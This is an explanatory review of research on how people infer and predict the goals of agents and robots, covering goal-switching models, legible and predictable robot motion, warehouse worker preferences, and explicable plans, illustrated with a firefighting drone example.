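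Two observers can therefore watch the same five steps and reach opposite conclusions. An observer who rules out a change of goal still thinks A is four times as likely as B and attributes the last two steps to noise, while one who allows a 10 per cent chance of a switch thinks the agent is now probably going to B.

The difference grows the longer the agent has been going the same way. After 30 steps toward A, an observer who assumes a fixed goal would need to see 30 steps toward B before considering the two goals equally likely. If *s* is 0.1, the belief in A never rises above 0.964, however many steps the agent takes toward it. Two steps back would then reduce it to 0.28, almost the same as if the agent had taken only three steps toward A before turning back.

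The same probability also limits how far ahead the observer can predict. If a supervisor who assumes *s* is 0.1 sees three steps toward A and then looks away for ten steps, their belief that the goal is A falls from 0.95 to 0.55. For a supervisor who assumes a fixed goal, it would still be 0.985 after those ten steps.

When *s* is 0.5, the agent is as likely to switch as to stay, so earlier steps carry no information and the model reduces to H, the rule of thumb that uses only the latest step. Baker and colleagues obtain H by setting a slightly different parameter, γ, to 1. Earlier steps become irrelevant at that value only if γ is the chance that the agent chooses its goal afresh, possibly choosing the same one again. With two equally likely targets, *s* is therefore half of γ, and with three it is two-thirds of γ.

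### What people judged in the mazes

In their first experiment, Baker and colleagues asked 16 people to watch a dot move through a simple maze with three goals marked A, B and C. The instructions described each dot as a member of an intelligent alien species on its way to a goal. Each of the 99 clips paused partway through, and participants rated how likely each goal was. The researchers averaged the ratings for each clip and compared them with each model's predictions.

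M2 matched people's judgments best, with a correlation of 0.97, ahead of H at 0.96, M3 at 0.93 and M1 at 0.82. It fit best with γ at 0.25. With three equally likely goals, that means about a 17 per cent chance of changing to a different goal after each move.

M2's lead over H was small, and on most clips all four models gave similar results. The useful evidence comes from clips where their results differed. In some mazes, a wall with a gap stood between the dot and the goals. If the dot went around the wall, B became less likely, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. A few moves later, the dot's latest movements fitted A and B equally well, so H assigned them about equal probability. People were still using the earlier part of the path and considered A nearly twice as likely as B.

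When the dot then turned clearly toward B, people switched to B at once. M1 still rated A more likely because of the earlier evidence. Only M2 matched people closely in both situations, since it keeps the history but lets strong new evidence outweigh it. In the drone example, a supervisor who judges like these participants will remember several minutes of flight toward Fire A but may still conclude from a sharp turn that the drone is now going somewhere else.

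In the second experiment, another 16 people saw the path up to its last pause and then rated which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. M2 again matched people's ratings best, with a correlation of 0.95, followed by H at 0.91. M3 and M1 were much lower, at 0.58 and 0.57.

The two-target example shows why M1 was bound to do badly at this task. If the goal never changes, as M1 assumes, the observer's belief after five steps applies to the whole path, so the probability of A is 0.80 at every point. With *s* at 0.1, an observer looking back would give goal A a probability of 0.91 at the first step, 0.80 at the third and 0.26 at the fifth, and can conclude that the agent was going to A and then changed its mind. People's ratings also varied along the path, which no model with a constant goal can reproduce.

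### No single number for persistence

The best-fitting γ was 0.25 in the first experiment and 0.65 in the second, although both used the same paths. This raises the chance of switching to a different goal on each move from about 17 to 43 per cent. If people used one fixed estimate of how long goals last, the two values of γ should have been close.

Part of the rise may come from how Baker and colleagues set up the task. The new instructions mentioned that scientists were not sure how the aliens decided where to go, which may have made the aliens seem less reliable. Asking what an agent had in mind at one moment may also suggest that it had something else in mind at another. The best-fitting β also fell from 2.0 to 0.5, which means that a model with noisier movement fitted people's judgments better. Because both parameters changed together, 0.65 does not isolate how often people expected a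 switch. The 0.25 from the first experiment is also approximate, because a range of settings around the best one worked nearly as well.

A third experiment, with 23 people, shows that observers can also change the kind of goal they attribute. Participants saw an agent travel to a goal. In some cases it set out from several starting points and made a detour through the same place each time. Participants then judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. The correlation with their judgments was 0.96 for M3, −0.03 for M1, and 0.54 for versions of M2 and H adapted to the task. When the agent kept making the same detour, people treated it as a deliberate stop and expected the agent to stop there again.

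In each experiment, the model that best matched people's judgments was also the one that best explained the movements they had seen. Baker and colleagues suggest that people assume an agent has whichever type of goal fits the behaviour they see. If so, a supervisor might learn to expect changes from a drone that often changes destination, and might be more surprised by the first turn of a very steady one. The experiments did not follow observers for long enough to test this.

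A software designer therefore cannot take a goal-switching probability from the maze study and put it into a drone's observer model. The probability also depends on what counts as a step. At 0.1 per step, a drone has a 43 per cent chance of keeping its goal throughout a flight of eight steps. If the designer divided the same flight into 80 shorter steps and left the probability at 0.1, that chance would fall to about 0.02 per cent.

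### When someone wants two things

Cheng and colleagues point out that most studies of this kind assume the agent wants only one thing. Real observers often know that someone has several desires, only some of which will lead to action. An observer who knows which desire the person has decided to act on has a better reason to expect the person to continue.

*People Expect Others to Plan with Consistency to Intention* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments in which people expected others to plan consistently with their intentions, even when those others had conflicting desires. This would mean that people expect others to persist with goals as they themselves do. The support is preliminary because the work appeared as a conference poster, and its abstract gives no sample sizes or effect sizes.

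Malle and Knobe (2001), in *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, propose that people use three kinds of information to tell an intention from a desire. An intention concerns the person's own action, whereas a desire can be for almost anything. Reasoning usually starts from a desire and results in an intention. And someone who intends to do something has settled on doing it, which they call commitment.

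In a test of the role of commitment, students filled in the missing verb in a sentence, choosing from verbs such as "want", "hope", "plan" and "decide". When the sentence described a woman who might move to Europe and had already given notice, 84 per cent chose a verb of intention. The figure was 41 per cent when the sentence mentioned only that the move would be next year, and 15 per cent when the move was a childhood dream for "some day". Similarly, 96 per cent chose a verb of intention for a woman who could be found at a particular Thai restaurant, but only 7 per cent did for someone who might go to a Thai restaurant or almost any other Asian one.

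These results come from two groups, of 109 and 206 students. They show that people distinguish a settled plan from a wish, but because they measure word choice, they do not show directly that the students would have been surprised if the woman had stayed at home. Malle and Knobe argue that the distinction is useful because a person's intention is the best predictor of what they will do next. The distinction also affects how people react to conflicts. Wanting to attend a talk and go running at the same time seems normal, but someone who intends to do both seems to have made a mistake.

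Observers cannot see commitment, so Malle and Knobe suggest that they look for signs of it. These signs are making an early investment, such as buying a concert ticket in advance, giving up other opportunities, and inviting criticism in case of failure, as people do when they announce a decision publicly. By these standards, a drone that flies past a nearer fire on its way to Fire A looks strongly committed. Its supervisor might infer a commitment even if the software was only following the most efficient route.

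### How much can simple mazes prove?

Baker and colleagues tested only 55 people in their three experiments, all from one university's subject pool. The mazes were flat and small, the agent could see everything, and the instructions described it as an intelligent being. In the first two experiments, the possible goals were marked with letters, but a supervisor watching a drone may not know all its possible goals, or whether it is pursuing one at all. The high correlations are between the models and averages across participants, so they do not show that each person reasoned in this way.

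These are good reasons to distrust the exact numbers, but they cast less doubt on the broader finding that people use an agent's history and still revise their view quickly after a clear turn. Each participant judged many clips, and a few careless answers would not explain how the clips with gaps in the wall separated the models. The infant studies used very different methods and also found that observers expect a goal to continue when the scene changes. Baker and colleagues say it is not yet clear whether their results will hold outside the laboratory.

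It can be hard to tell whether an observer expects the goal to change or has forgotten earlier steps, because both make recent movements count for more. In a 2022 study by Cheng and colleagues, a Bayesian model that did not allow for changes of goal made more extreme judgments than people did. They suggest that the model assumed too little randomness in the movement, or that people forgot some of the earlier path. An observer who allowed for changes of goal would also make less extreme judgments. In the maze study, a line on the screen recorded the whole path, so forgetting is a weaker explanation there, although participants may still have paid more attention to the end of the line.

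Turning back can also mean that the agent planned badly. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that heads for a gem behind locked doors, discovers that it needs another key and goes back for it. M1 would have to treat the return as noise, and M2 might treat it as a change of goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead model an agent that plans only part of the way, acts, and then plans again from wherever it has reached. Their program can therefore infer that the agent is replanning toward the same gem. In tests on a range of planning problems with more structure than a simple maze, it often identified the right goal even when the agent backtracked or failed.

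This matters for the drone because it may turn away from Fire A to collect more water. An observer model that includes only fixed and changing goals could wrongly predict that the supervisor will think the drone has abandoned the fire. A supervisor who knows that the tank is small may expect the drone to go back for water.

### Does the same hold for robots?

People can attribute a goal without seeing a human body. The agents in the infant experiments included a circle and a red block, and the adults in the maze study watched dots. Robson and Kuhlmeier also cite studies in which infants attributed goals to non-human agents and to movements that no body could make. But they note that infants seem to attribute goals only to things that are alive or appear to move like living things. Many drones and robots would probably appear to move that way.

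There is much less evidence about adults watching real robots. The researchers told the maze participants that the dots were intelligent, but a supervisor has to judge whether a machine's movement is purposeful, which is harder because the machine may be faulty. Someone who knows how the software works may also expect the machine to switch goals more readily than a person would.

Most work on commitment between people and robots is conceptual. *The Sense of Commitment in Human–Robot Interaction* allows that one partner can feel the other is committed even when the other has no sense of commitment. On this account, a supervisor could come to rely on the drone's flight to Fire A as if it were a commitment, even though the drone made no promise and nothing in its software corresponds to one.

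*Commitments in Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) distinguishes two kinds of expectation this supervisor might have. A descriptive expectation is a prediction. If a friend always orders beer and one evening orders something else, you may be surprised but have no reason to complain. A normative expectation is one people feel entitled to hold someone to, and breaking it leads to blame or a demand for justification. The maze experiments measured only predictions. A supervisor who has merely noticed where the drone is heading may be surprised when it turns, but one who has assigned it to Fire A and told a ground crew to count on it will probably also want to know why.

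## Motion that shows a goal and motion that matches expectation

A person watching a robot may want to infer its goal from its movement, or to predict its movement from a goal they already know. Motion that makes one easier can make the other harder. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) defines the two properties separately, and engineers still use its definitions to plan how robots move around people.

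### Two inferences in opposite directions

Predictability depends on an inference from goal to action. Suppose a robot arm is in front of two cups, and an onlooker knows that it will pick up the one on the right. Before the arm moves, the onlooker expects it to take a certain path, probably a straight one. The closer the actual path is to the expected one, the more predictable the motion is.

Legibility depends on inferring the goal from the action. This time the onlooker does not know which cup the robot will pick up and has to work it out from the movement. A path is legible if the onlooker can identify the right cup quickly and confidently from only the first part of the movement.

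Predictable motion is not always legible, though roboticists had often assumed it was. It is legible when only one goal could explain the movement. But if the cups are close together, the straight paths to them are nearly the same at first, so a perfectly predictable reach does not reveal its target until late. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare the two kinds of motion to handwriting. People write their diaries in their everyday hand, which is what their friends would expect, but write more carefully when someone else has to read the result.

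### Scoring a path

Both scores start from a cost, C, which represents what the observer expects the robot to economise on. It could be the length of the path. Dragan and Srinivasa mostly use the squared speed added up over the whole movement, which is lowest for a straight path at a steady speed. Predictability falls exponentially as the cost rises:

predictability = exp(−C(path))

Here exp(*x*) means *e* raised to the power *x*.

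For legibility, the robot has to estimate how probable the observer finds each goal partway through the movement. Let *S* be the starting position, *Q* the present one, and V(*Q*, *G*) the lowest possible cost of getting from *Q* to goal *G*. Bayes' rule then gives an estimate of the same kind as inverse planning:

P(*G* | path from *S* to *Q*) ∝ P(*G*) × exp(−C(*S* to *Q*) − V(*Q*, *G*)) / exp(−V(*S*, *G*))

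The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The fraction compares the best way of completing the movement already under way with the best path from the start. If the hand has gone out of its way for a particular goal, the fraction for that goal is small. (Strictly, the observer should consider every possible way of completing the movement. Dragan and Srinivasa approximate the total using only the cheapest.)

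The cost so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels out. The estimate therefore depends on where the hand started and where it is now, not on the route between them.

The legibility score is an average of the true goal's probability over the whole movement:

legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to *t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* / ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*

The function *f*(*t*) sets how much each moment counts. A common choice is *T* − *t*, where *T* is the duration of the movement. Early moments then count most, and the last moment, when the hand is already at the cup, has zero weight. To make a legible path, the planner starts with the most predictable one and repeatedly bends it to raise this score.

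### Why the legible path swings wide

Suppose the cups are 40 cm in front of the hand, one 10 cm to the right of centre and the other 10 cm to the left. The robot is reaching for the one on the right, and the observer initially considers the two cups equally likely targets. For simplicity, let a path's cost be its length, with one unit for every 5 cm.

The direct path is 41.2 cm long. On a wider path, the hand might be 8 cm to the right after a quarter of the time and 12 cm after half, before curving back to the cup. The table shows the probability the formula assigns to the right-hand cup.

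| Time elapsed | Direct path | Wide path |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A quarter | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Half | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Three quarters | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| All | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Averaging these five values with weights that fall steadily to zero gives a legibility of 0.60 for the direct path and 0.69 for the wide one. The wide path is only 2.7 cm longer, but its predictability is 58 per cent of the direct path's. The wide path is more legible because it would be a poor way to reach the cup on the left. Animators have long exaggerated movements for the same reason, but Dragan and Srinivasa did not program the robot to exaggerate, and the bend resulted from the optimisation.

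How far the path should bend depends on the scene. Cups that are closer together need a wider swing. If the robot is reaching for the middle of three cups in a row, the straight path is also the most legible, because a bend to either side would suggest one of the outer cups. The legible path may pass closer to an obstacle than people expect if that helps to rule out another goal.

Robots that adapt their movements to human participants can arrive at similar shapes without this formula. In *Adaptation and Transfer of Robot Motion Policies for Close Proximity Human-Robot Interaction*, when three goals were in a horizontal row, the learned paths to the outer two bent outward and those to the central one stayed near the middle. When the goals were in a vertical line, the paths varied much more from case to case.

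### A dot, a robot and a human arm

In the 2013 experiment, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa tested whether people could tell the two properties apart. They showed 432 people, recruited online, videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a person reaching toward one of two nearby objects. The person's head was out of the picture so that their gaze could not reveal the target. The dot, the robot and the person each had a direct path and an exaggerated one.

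To measure predictability, the researchers told participants the goal and had them draw the path they expected. Participants then watched the videos and rated how well each path matched their expectation, from 1 to 7. Direct paths scored 0.8 points higher on average than exaggerated ones. To measure legibility, other participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. They earned more points for earlier correct answers and none for wrong answers. Exaggerated paths averaged 6.75 points and direct ones 5.73, while random guessing would have averaged 2.5.

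Both differences were statistically significant but small. The direct path was also no more predictable than the exaggerated one when HERB was reaching. Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how they expected HERB to move, and got five different answers. One thought HERB's hand was so large that it would knock over the other object unless it reached from the side. Another expected HERB to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would push against the other object for support.

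These answers expose a weakness in the method, which depends on knowing what cost the observer expects the robot to minimise. A short, smooth path is a reasonable guess for a dot on a screen, but people may have no shared expectation of how an unfamiliar machine with two jointed arms will move.

### When exaggeration stops helping

The formula also doesn't limit how far the planner can widen the path. When the cost is based on squared speed, moving the hand further right always makes the right-hand cup a little more probable. A person watching would eventually suspect that the robot was broken or was going somewhere else, but the formula excludes those possibilities because it divides all the probability between the two cups.

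The problem appears when we add a third possibility, "neither cup", to the earlier example. It has a fixed weight of 0.05 however the hand moves, compared with 1 for a perfectly direct approach to a cup. The hand moves in a straight line to a point 20 cm ahead and some distance to the right, and the table gives the probability at that point that the right-hand cup is the goal.

| Distance to the right | Only two cups considered | "Neither cup" also considered |
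|---|---|---|
| 5 cm (direct path) | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 12 cm | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 20 cm | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| 40 cm | 0.97 | less than 0.01 |

In *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa deal with this by setting a maximum cost, β. The planner can exaggerate the motion by any amount as long as C(path) ≤ β. They call this range a trust region because they trust the formula only inside it.

They tested seven limits with a dot moving toward one of two goals. The tightest limit allowed only the direct path, and the others were 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. Each person saw one path and stopped the video when they felt sure of the goal, which gave 297 responses. Paths with a limit of 20 or more were significantly more legible than the direct one. The average score was highest at 40. It did not fall significantly at higher limits, which the researchers had not expected.

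With the loosest limits, most people either answered almost at once or waited until the end. The average hid this split, and the scores gave little information about the middle of the movement. In a follow-up, 90 people saw exactly half the path, then guessed the goal and rated their confidence. They were more confident at a limit of 40 than at the tightest limit or at 320. People who saw the path with a limit of 320 were also much more likely to think the dot was going to neither goal.

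The value of 40 applies only to that dot and that scene, so a designer would have to test another robot with people to find its limit.

The same problem arises whenever the observer's list of possible goals differs from the robot's. If the drone curves away from Fire B to show that it is flying to Fire A, a supervisor who doesn't know about Fire B may mistake the curve for a steering fault.

### Making tea with a robot

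People watching a video of a robot only have to guess its goal. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people prepare tea orders alongside a real robot. The robot reached for one of several coloured cups, and the participant collected ingredients of the matching colour, so knowing the cup early saved time.

Each participant worked with three kinds of motion. Functional motion only had to reach the cup without hitting anything, as in most industrial robots. Predictable motion took an efficient path, and legible motion exaggerated its path to show which cup was the goal. All three took the same time. The main test was the third order, for which the cups were close together.

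Participants identified the cup fastest with legible motion, taking a third less time than with predictable motion. They took by far the longest with functional motion. Seventeen of the 18 were faster with legible than with predictable motion, and 12 preferred legible motion overall. When the cups were far apart, the predictable and legible paths worked equally well.

The benefit only partly carried over to the whole task. Fifteen participants finished sooner with legible than with predictable motion, but the average difference was not statistically significant. Some people identified the cup early, then paused to look back at the robot and check. The researchers also made the comparison with functional motion deliberately harsh by generating several functional paths and using the least legible one.

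Participants tended to rate legible motion as more predictable too, even though it was less direct. A few called the direct path inefficient or mistakenly said it had started toward the wrong cup. The researchers suspected that people were mistaking ease of coordination for a match with their expectations, so they asked 16 other people, who had no task to perform, to picture the robot's movement and then choose between two videos. They chose the direct path about 70 per cent of the time. An engineer who just asks co-workers whether a robot is predictable may therefore be measuring how easy it is to work with.

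People were surprisingly relaxed around the functional motion and complained mainly that it was hard to coordinate with. However, in another co-worker task, Heraiz Bekkis, Ganesh and colleagues (2020) used changes in people's behaviour to measure their discomfort, and found that perceived uncertainty about the robot's movement was one of the main causes.

### Learning what observers expect

The cost that people expect is often unknown, so researchers have tried to learn it. *SLOT-V* (2022) replaced the handwritten formula with an observer model trained on examples. More recent systems often use diffusion models, which generate a movement by refining random noise step by step. According to *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026), one earlier diffusion system did not account for how ambiguous the scene was, and someone had to set the amount of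 exaggeration by hand. The 2026 work was meant to remove both limitations.

Learning avoids the need to guess a cost function, but a model trained on one group of observers may not suit another. People can also get used to how a robot moves. Dragan and Srinivasa found that people became significantly better at predicting a robot's movements after watching it, but the benefit depended on how natural the movements were. Unnatural movements can remain hard to predict even after practice.

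A robot may also need to show which goal it infers a person has, rather than a goal of its own. This happens when software helps a person steer a robot arm, because the arm is supposed to go where the person wants. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), the arm's movement shows the inferred goal, and the amount of control the software takes over shows how confident it is in that inference.

Extra observers and extra objects complicate all of these methods. Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, point out that planners usually assume the observer sees the entire path. Their planner scores the path's legibility for each observer, using only the part that observer can see, and then combines the scores. If a shelf hides a bend from one observer, the bend adds nothing to that observer's score. *Legibot* (2024), a planner for service robots that deliver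 items to people, also accounts for where each person is standing and which way they are facing.

People can learn less about a robot's goal from a bend in its path when there are many objects close together. In *Through the Clutter* (2024), participants watched a robot reach into a group of 20 objects and ranked their five best guesses at its target after each part of the movement. Their guesses were further from the target than in a scene with few objects. With so many objects close together, a robot that moves away from one usually moves toward another.

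### Passing a robot in a corridor

Someone walking toward a robot in a corridor already knows it is going to the other end, but they need to know which side it will pass on. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) compared five ways of controlling a robot in a corridor two metres wide. Forty-five people walked back and forth past it, putting stickers on a board at each end.

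One version made the robot's destination legible by driving straight along the middle of the corridor, because the most direct path in a corridor is also the one that shows the destination most clearly. Another version showed a passing side chosen at random beforehand. Two more adjusted the side to the person's movement, either by predicting which side the person would take or by reinforcing whichever side was already emerging. The last version only avoided collisions.

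The table gives the average rating of the robot's competence on a nine-point scale. It also shows how long before their closest approach the two were already on course to pass each other at a comfortable distance.

| What the robot's motion showed | Competence | Seconds before passing |
|---|---|---|
| Passing side, reinforcing the emerging one | 5.75 | 1.63 |
| Passing side, adjusted to a prediction | 5.66 | 1.16 |
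| Passing side, fixed at random | 5.05 | 1.22 |
| Nothing in particular | 5.05 | 0.28 |
| Destination | 4.62 | 0.08 |

Making the destination legible was therefore no better than not trying to be legible, and people changed speed most abruptly around the robot that showed its destination. When a robot showed which side it would take, people settled the encounter earlier even if the side was random, so politeness alone does not explain the benefit. However, the two adaptive versions also did more of the avoiding, which people may have valued for its own sake.

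In a second study, another 45 people answered questions about an audio recording as they walked. They no longer rated the versions of the robot differently, but they still settled encounters sooner with the two adaptive versions than with the one that only avoided collisions. The robot moved at about a third of normal walking speed and met one person at a time, so neither study shows what happens in a crowd.

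### What warehouse workers asked for

Most of these experiments lasted under an hour, but warehouse workers may spend years around the same robots. Fraune and Knepper, in *But Where Are You Going?!*, combined five small studies at Amazon warehouses, where robots move carts among people doing the same job. They held focus groups with 24 workers, and one of the researchers worked a shift moving carts. In the other studies, 16 people walked around with a robot, 11 workers and managers discussed a newer model, and 20 people acted out encounters, playing both robots and people.

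Workers wanted consistency above all. They asked for smooth movement without sudden reversals, straight paths at a steady distance from the walls, and behaviour that did not change when someone was in a hurry. In the 16-person study, which was mainly about the robot's lights, participants mentioned its motion twice as often as safety.

No worker suggested anything like legible motion, such as turning earlier than necessary. Even when they played robots meeting someone head-on, they signalled a side the way a car does. They wanted to know where each robot was going, so the goal was not always obvious to them. They also recommended that robots keep off-centre in the aisles, which would show the passing side well in advance without exaggerated movement.

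Experience probably explains part of the difference from the laboratory. Cart workers often infer where a colleague is going from the load, because empty pallet jacks (hand-operated lifting trolleys) usually go toward the centre of the building and full ones toward the loading doors. This knowledge goes into the prior, P(*G*), in the formula. When the context already makes one goal very likely, observers learn little more from a bend in the path, and it matters more that the motion matches what they expect.

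Consistency is compatible with the corridor results, where the robots that adapted to people did best. A robot can adapt according to a consistent rule, for example by always moving aside for a loaded cart. Workers asked for this too, once the researchers told them that future robots might be capable of it. At first, most had assumed that robots were too simple to adjust to anyone.

These studies recorded what people said they wanted, and a single researcher sorted the comments into themes. Fraune and Knepper acknowledge that workers might change their minds after trying what they had asked for. They also think legible motion could still be useful in warehouses and recommend testing it there.

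### When the robot changes its target

A legible path helps people identify the robot's current goal sooner. If the robot then changes its goal, they will have become more confident about a goal it no longer has.

Suppose the robot in the two-cup example switches to the left-hand cup halfway through the reach and moves straight toward it. At that moment, an observer who has seen the direct path gives the right-hand cup a probability of 0.71, and one who has seen the wide path gives it 0.87. The formula gives the left-hand cup the higher probability only once the hand crosses the centre line, which takes another 8 cm of movement after the direct path and 16 cm after the wide one. The legible, wide start therefore roughly doubles the distance the hand travels while the observer still favours the wrong cup.

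The robot can make up some of this distance by exaggerating the turn as well. If the hand first moves straight left, it crosses the centre line after 12 cm instead of 16. But an abrupt sideways movement may look like a fault, and the trust region study used only smooth paths toward a single goal.

The formula assumes a fixed goal, so an observer who allows for goal-switching, as people did in the maze study, might change their mind sooner after the turn. One who demands strong evidence would take longer. *I've Changed My Mind* (2025) describes a strict rule for the reverse case, where a robot watches a person. The robot concludes that the person has switched goals only when no selection of their past actions fits any known goal.

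In no known experiment does a robot start legibly toward one target and then turn to another. The closest evidence comes from the tea study, where the functional path could seem to head for the wrong cup until almost the end. One participant said the robot had "tricked me", and another said it seemed to have its own agenda. But that robot had the same target all along, and its path was erratic as well as misleading. The corridor robots did change which side they signalled, with good results, but they did so to suit the person walking toward them. Abe, Hu and colleagues (2024) studied unanticipated actions by a robot arm that 35 participants were themselves moving to catch falling coins in a game.

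*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) describes the effect of legible motion on supervisors' corrections as largely unexplored. If legible motion had made a supervisor sure that the drone was flying to Fire A, the supervisor might be quicker to call it back when it turned.

Even so, a robot that occasionally changes its target may do better with a legible start. If the arm switches cups in one reach out of ten, then at the halfway point the cup it finally picks up has an average probability of 0.66 on the direct path and 0.80 on the wide one. The benefit disappears only when the arm switches half the time.

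This average assumes that a wrong belief does no more harm than a right one does good. Whether that holds depends on what people do with the information. In the tea study, an early guess let participants start collecting ingredients, and they would have lost a few seconds if there had been a switch. At one switch in ten, legibility stops being useful on average when the loss from acting on a wrong guess is more than nine times the gain from acting on a right one. A ground crew that has driven up to the ridge to meet the drone could easily lose that much.

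## Plans that people find sensible and can foresee

An engineer can often guess which movements will look sensible, but sequences of tasks are harder to judge. *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a robot that has to darken a room. It could adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. Breaking the bulbs might take the least effort if the robot cannot easily move around, but people who know the robot's goal and not this limitation would find the plan absurd.

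### Judging a plan by the observer's model

Explicability is how close a plan comes to one the observer would find sensible, given what the observer believes about the agent. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018) defines it by cost. Let M be the model that the person holds of the robot, and π\* the best plan according to M. A plan π is explicable when

cost of π in M ≈ cost of π\* in M

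Both costs come from the person's model, even where that model is wrong.

Suppose a robot in a storeroom has to take a parcel to the office next door, and a manager is tracking it on a floor plan. The manager thinks the connecting door is clear, but a pile of boxes has fallen against it. The robot could push slowly through the boxes or go around through the lobby.

| Plan | Minutes in the robot's model | Minutes in the manager's model |
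|---|---|---|
| Go through the door, hand over the parcel | 8 + 1 = 9 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Go to the lobby, go from there to the office, hand over the parcel | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 |

The robot's best plan is the three-action one. In the manager's model it wastes four minutes, so it looks inexplicable. The door plan is perfectly explicable by this definition, although it takes the robot three minutes longer. (The manager would probably be puzzled to see the robot stuck at the door for eight minutes, but the manager's model contains no boxes, so the definition does not anticipate this.)

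Zhang and colleagues' planner minimises a plan's cost plus α times its distance from the expected plan, where α is a weight. If the distance is the number of minutes the plan seems to waste, the lobby plan scores 6 + 4α and the door plan scores 9. The robot takes the lobby plan when α is below 0.75 and the door plan, pushing through the boxes, when α is above 0.75.

The manager's view can change during the journey. In the manager's model, carrying on from the lobby takes three minutes and going back through the door takes five. Carrying on is now the best plan in both models, so only the first action was surprising. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) allows for this with a score based on expectations that change as the person watches. A plan can also make sense at first and stop making sense later, as Chakraborti and colleagues point out.

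### Learning what people find sensible

To estimate explicability without knowing the observer's model, Zhang and colleagues had people watch a plan one action at a time and label each action with the task it seemed to serve, or leave it blank if it seemed to serve none. The plan's explicability is the share of its actions that people labeled. The manager might leave the trip to the lobby blank and label the other two actions "deliver", which gives a score of 0.67. A statistical model learns to predict the labels for new plans, and the planner uses the predictions to look for plans that will score well.

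The researchers tested this with a robot that built towers from light and heavy blocks. The blocks looked identical, but heavy ones took more effort to lift, so the robot's lowest-effort plan sometimes included apparently pointless extra moves. Thirteen people labelled videos of two plans for each of eight problems. The average explicability was 0.98 for the learned planner and 0.78 for the one that minimised effort. People rated how comprehensible the plans were at 9.65 and 6.92 out of 10, respectively. The researchers tested only problems where the lowest-effort plan was likely to look odd, so the difference would probably be smaller in everyday work.

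Chakraborti and colleagues object that people can often tell what an action is for without having expected it. The manager might work out that the robot is delivering the parcel through the lobby, label the trip accordingly, and still be surprised. They also doubt that a model trained on many people's labels will suit each individual, because expectations about tasks vary so much.

Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, begin with an explicit version of the person's model. They use it to generate the plans the person would expect, then measure how far the robot's plan is from the nearest of them in three ways:

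- Action distance is the proportion of all the actions in the two plans that the plans do not share.
- Causal-link distance makes the same comparison for links between actions, where one action brings about a condition that the next one needs.
- State distance compares the situation after each step and counts any extra step as a complete mismatch.

The lobby plan and the door plan contain four different actions between them and share only the handover, so the action distance is 0.75. They share no causal links, so the causal-link distance is 1. If each state records only where the robot is and whether it has delivered the parcel, the state distance is 0.78. A regression model learns to predict the score people would give from these three distances.

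Kulkarni and colleagues built the person's model for a simulated self-driving car from the answers of 20 licensed drivers. All 20 thought the car should signal before changing lanes. They disagreed about whether it should signal whenever it drifts from the centre of its lane, so the researchers left that rule out. Ten people then scored plans for 13 new problems, and the explicable plan scored higher than the most efficient one every time. It was just as efficient in six of the problems and less efficient in the other seven. Sometimes a plan can be made explicable without losing efficiency by moving an action, such as signalling before a lane change instead of after it.

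*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) proposes collecting data on how people expect a robot to move. The data would include examples of the motion a person would choose or approve of in a given situation, and corrections people make while the robot is acting.

### Letting the first actions foretell the rest

A sensible plan may still leave people unsure what will happen next. Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, measure this with *t*-predictability, the probability that someone who knows the goal and has seen the first *t* actions can correctly infer all the others:

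P(*a*ₜ₊₁, …, *a*_T | *S*, *G*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ)

Here *S* is the starting state, *G* is the goal and *T* is the number of actions in the plan. The observer follows the noisy-rational model, so this probability is

exp(−β × cost of the remaining actions) / Σ exp(−β × cost of each possible way to finish)

Suppose the drone has to visit three fires. Fire A is two minutes from base. Fires B and C are each three minutes from base, one minute from each other and five minutes from A. The supervisor knows which fires are on the list but not their order. With β at 1, the formula gives these results:

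| Order | Total flight | Chance of predicting the whole order before take-off | Chance of predicting the rest after the first fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 8 minutes | 36% | 50% |
| B, C, A | 9 minutes | 13% | 98% |

After A, the drone could visit B and C in either order equally quickly, so the supervisor can only guess which comes next. After B, almost any sensible pilot would go to C next. A 1-predictable planner therefore goes to B first, adding a minute of flying to make the rest of the mission clear. The formula leaves out the cost of the first *t* actions, so a planner that uses only this formula will accept any beginning, however strange or slow.

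Fisac and colleagues tested three planners online, with *t* set to 0, 1 or 2. They analysed data from 200 people, who watched a robot visit none, one or two of five or six targets and then clicked on the rest in the order they expected the robot to visit them. Predictions were most accurate when the planner's *t* matched the number of targets people had seen, although for those who had seen two, the difference between the 1- and 2-predictable planners was not statistically significant. Across layouts and conditions, the formula's probabilities correlated with people's success rate at 0.87. The researchers chose layouts where the method should help most, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere.

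People did not always like the robot they could predict best. The 2-predictable robot's first two moves could seem senseless, and one participant who had seen fewer than two moves wanted to "beat this robot against a wall". Even people who had seen both moves did not prefer it to the 1-predictable robot. Fisac and colleagues suggest that a planner should balance predictability at several points in the plan.

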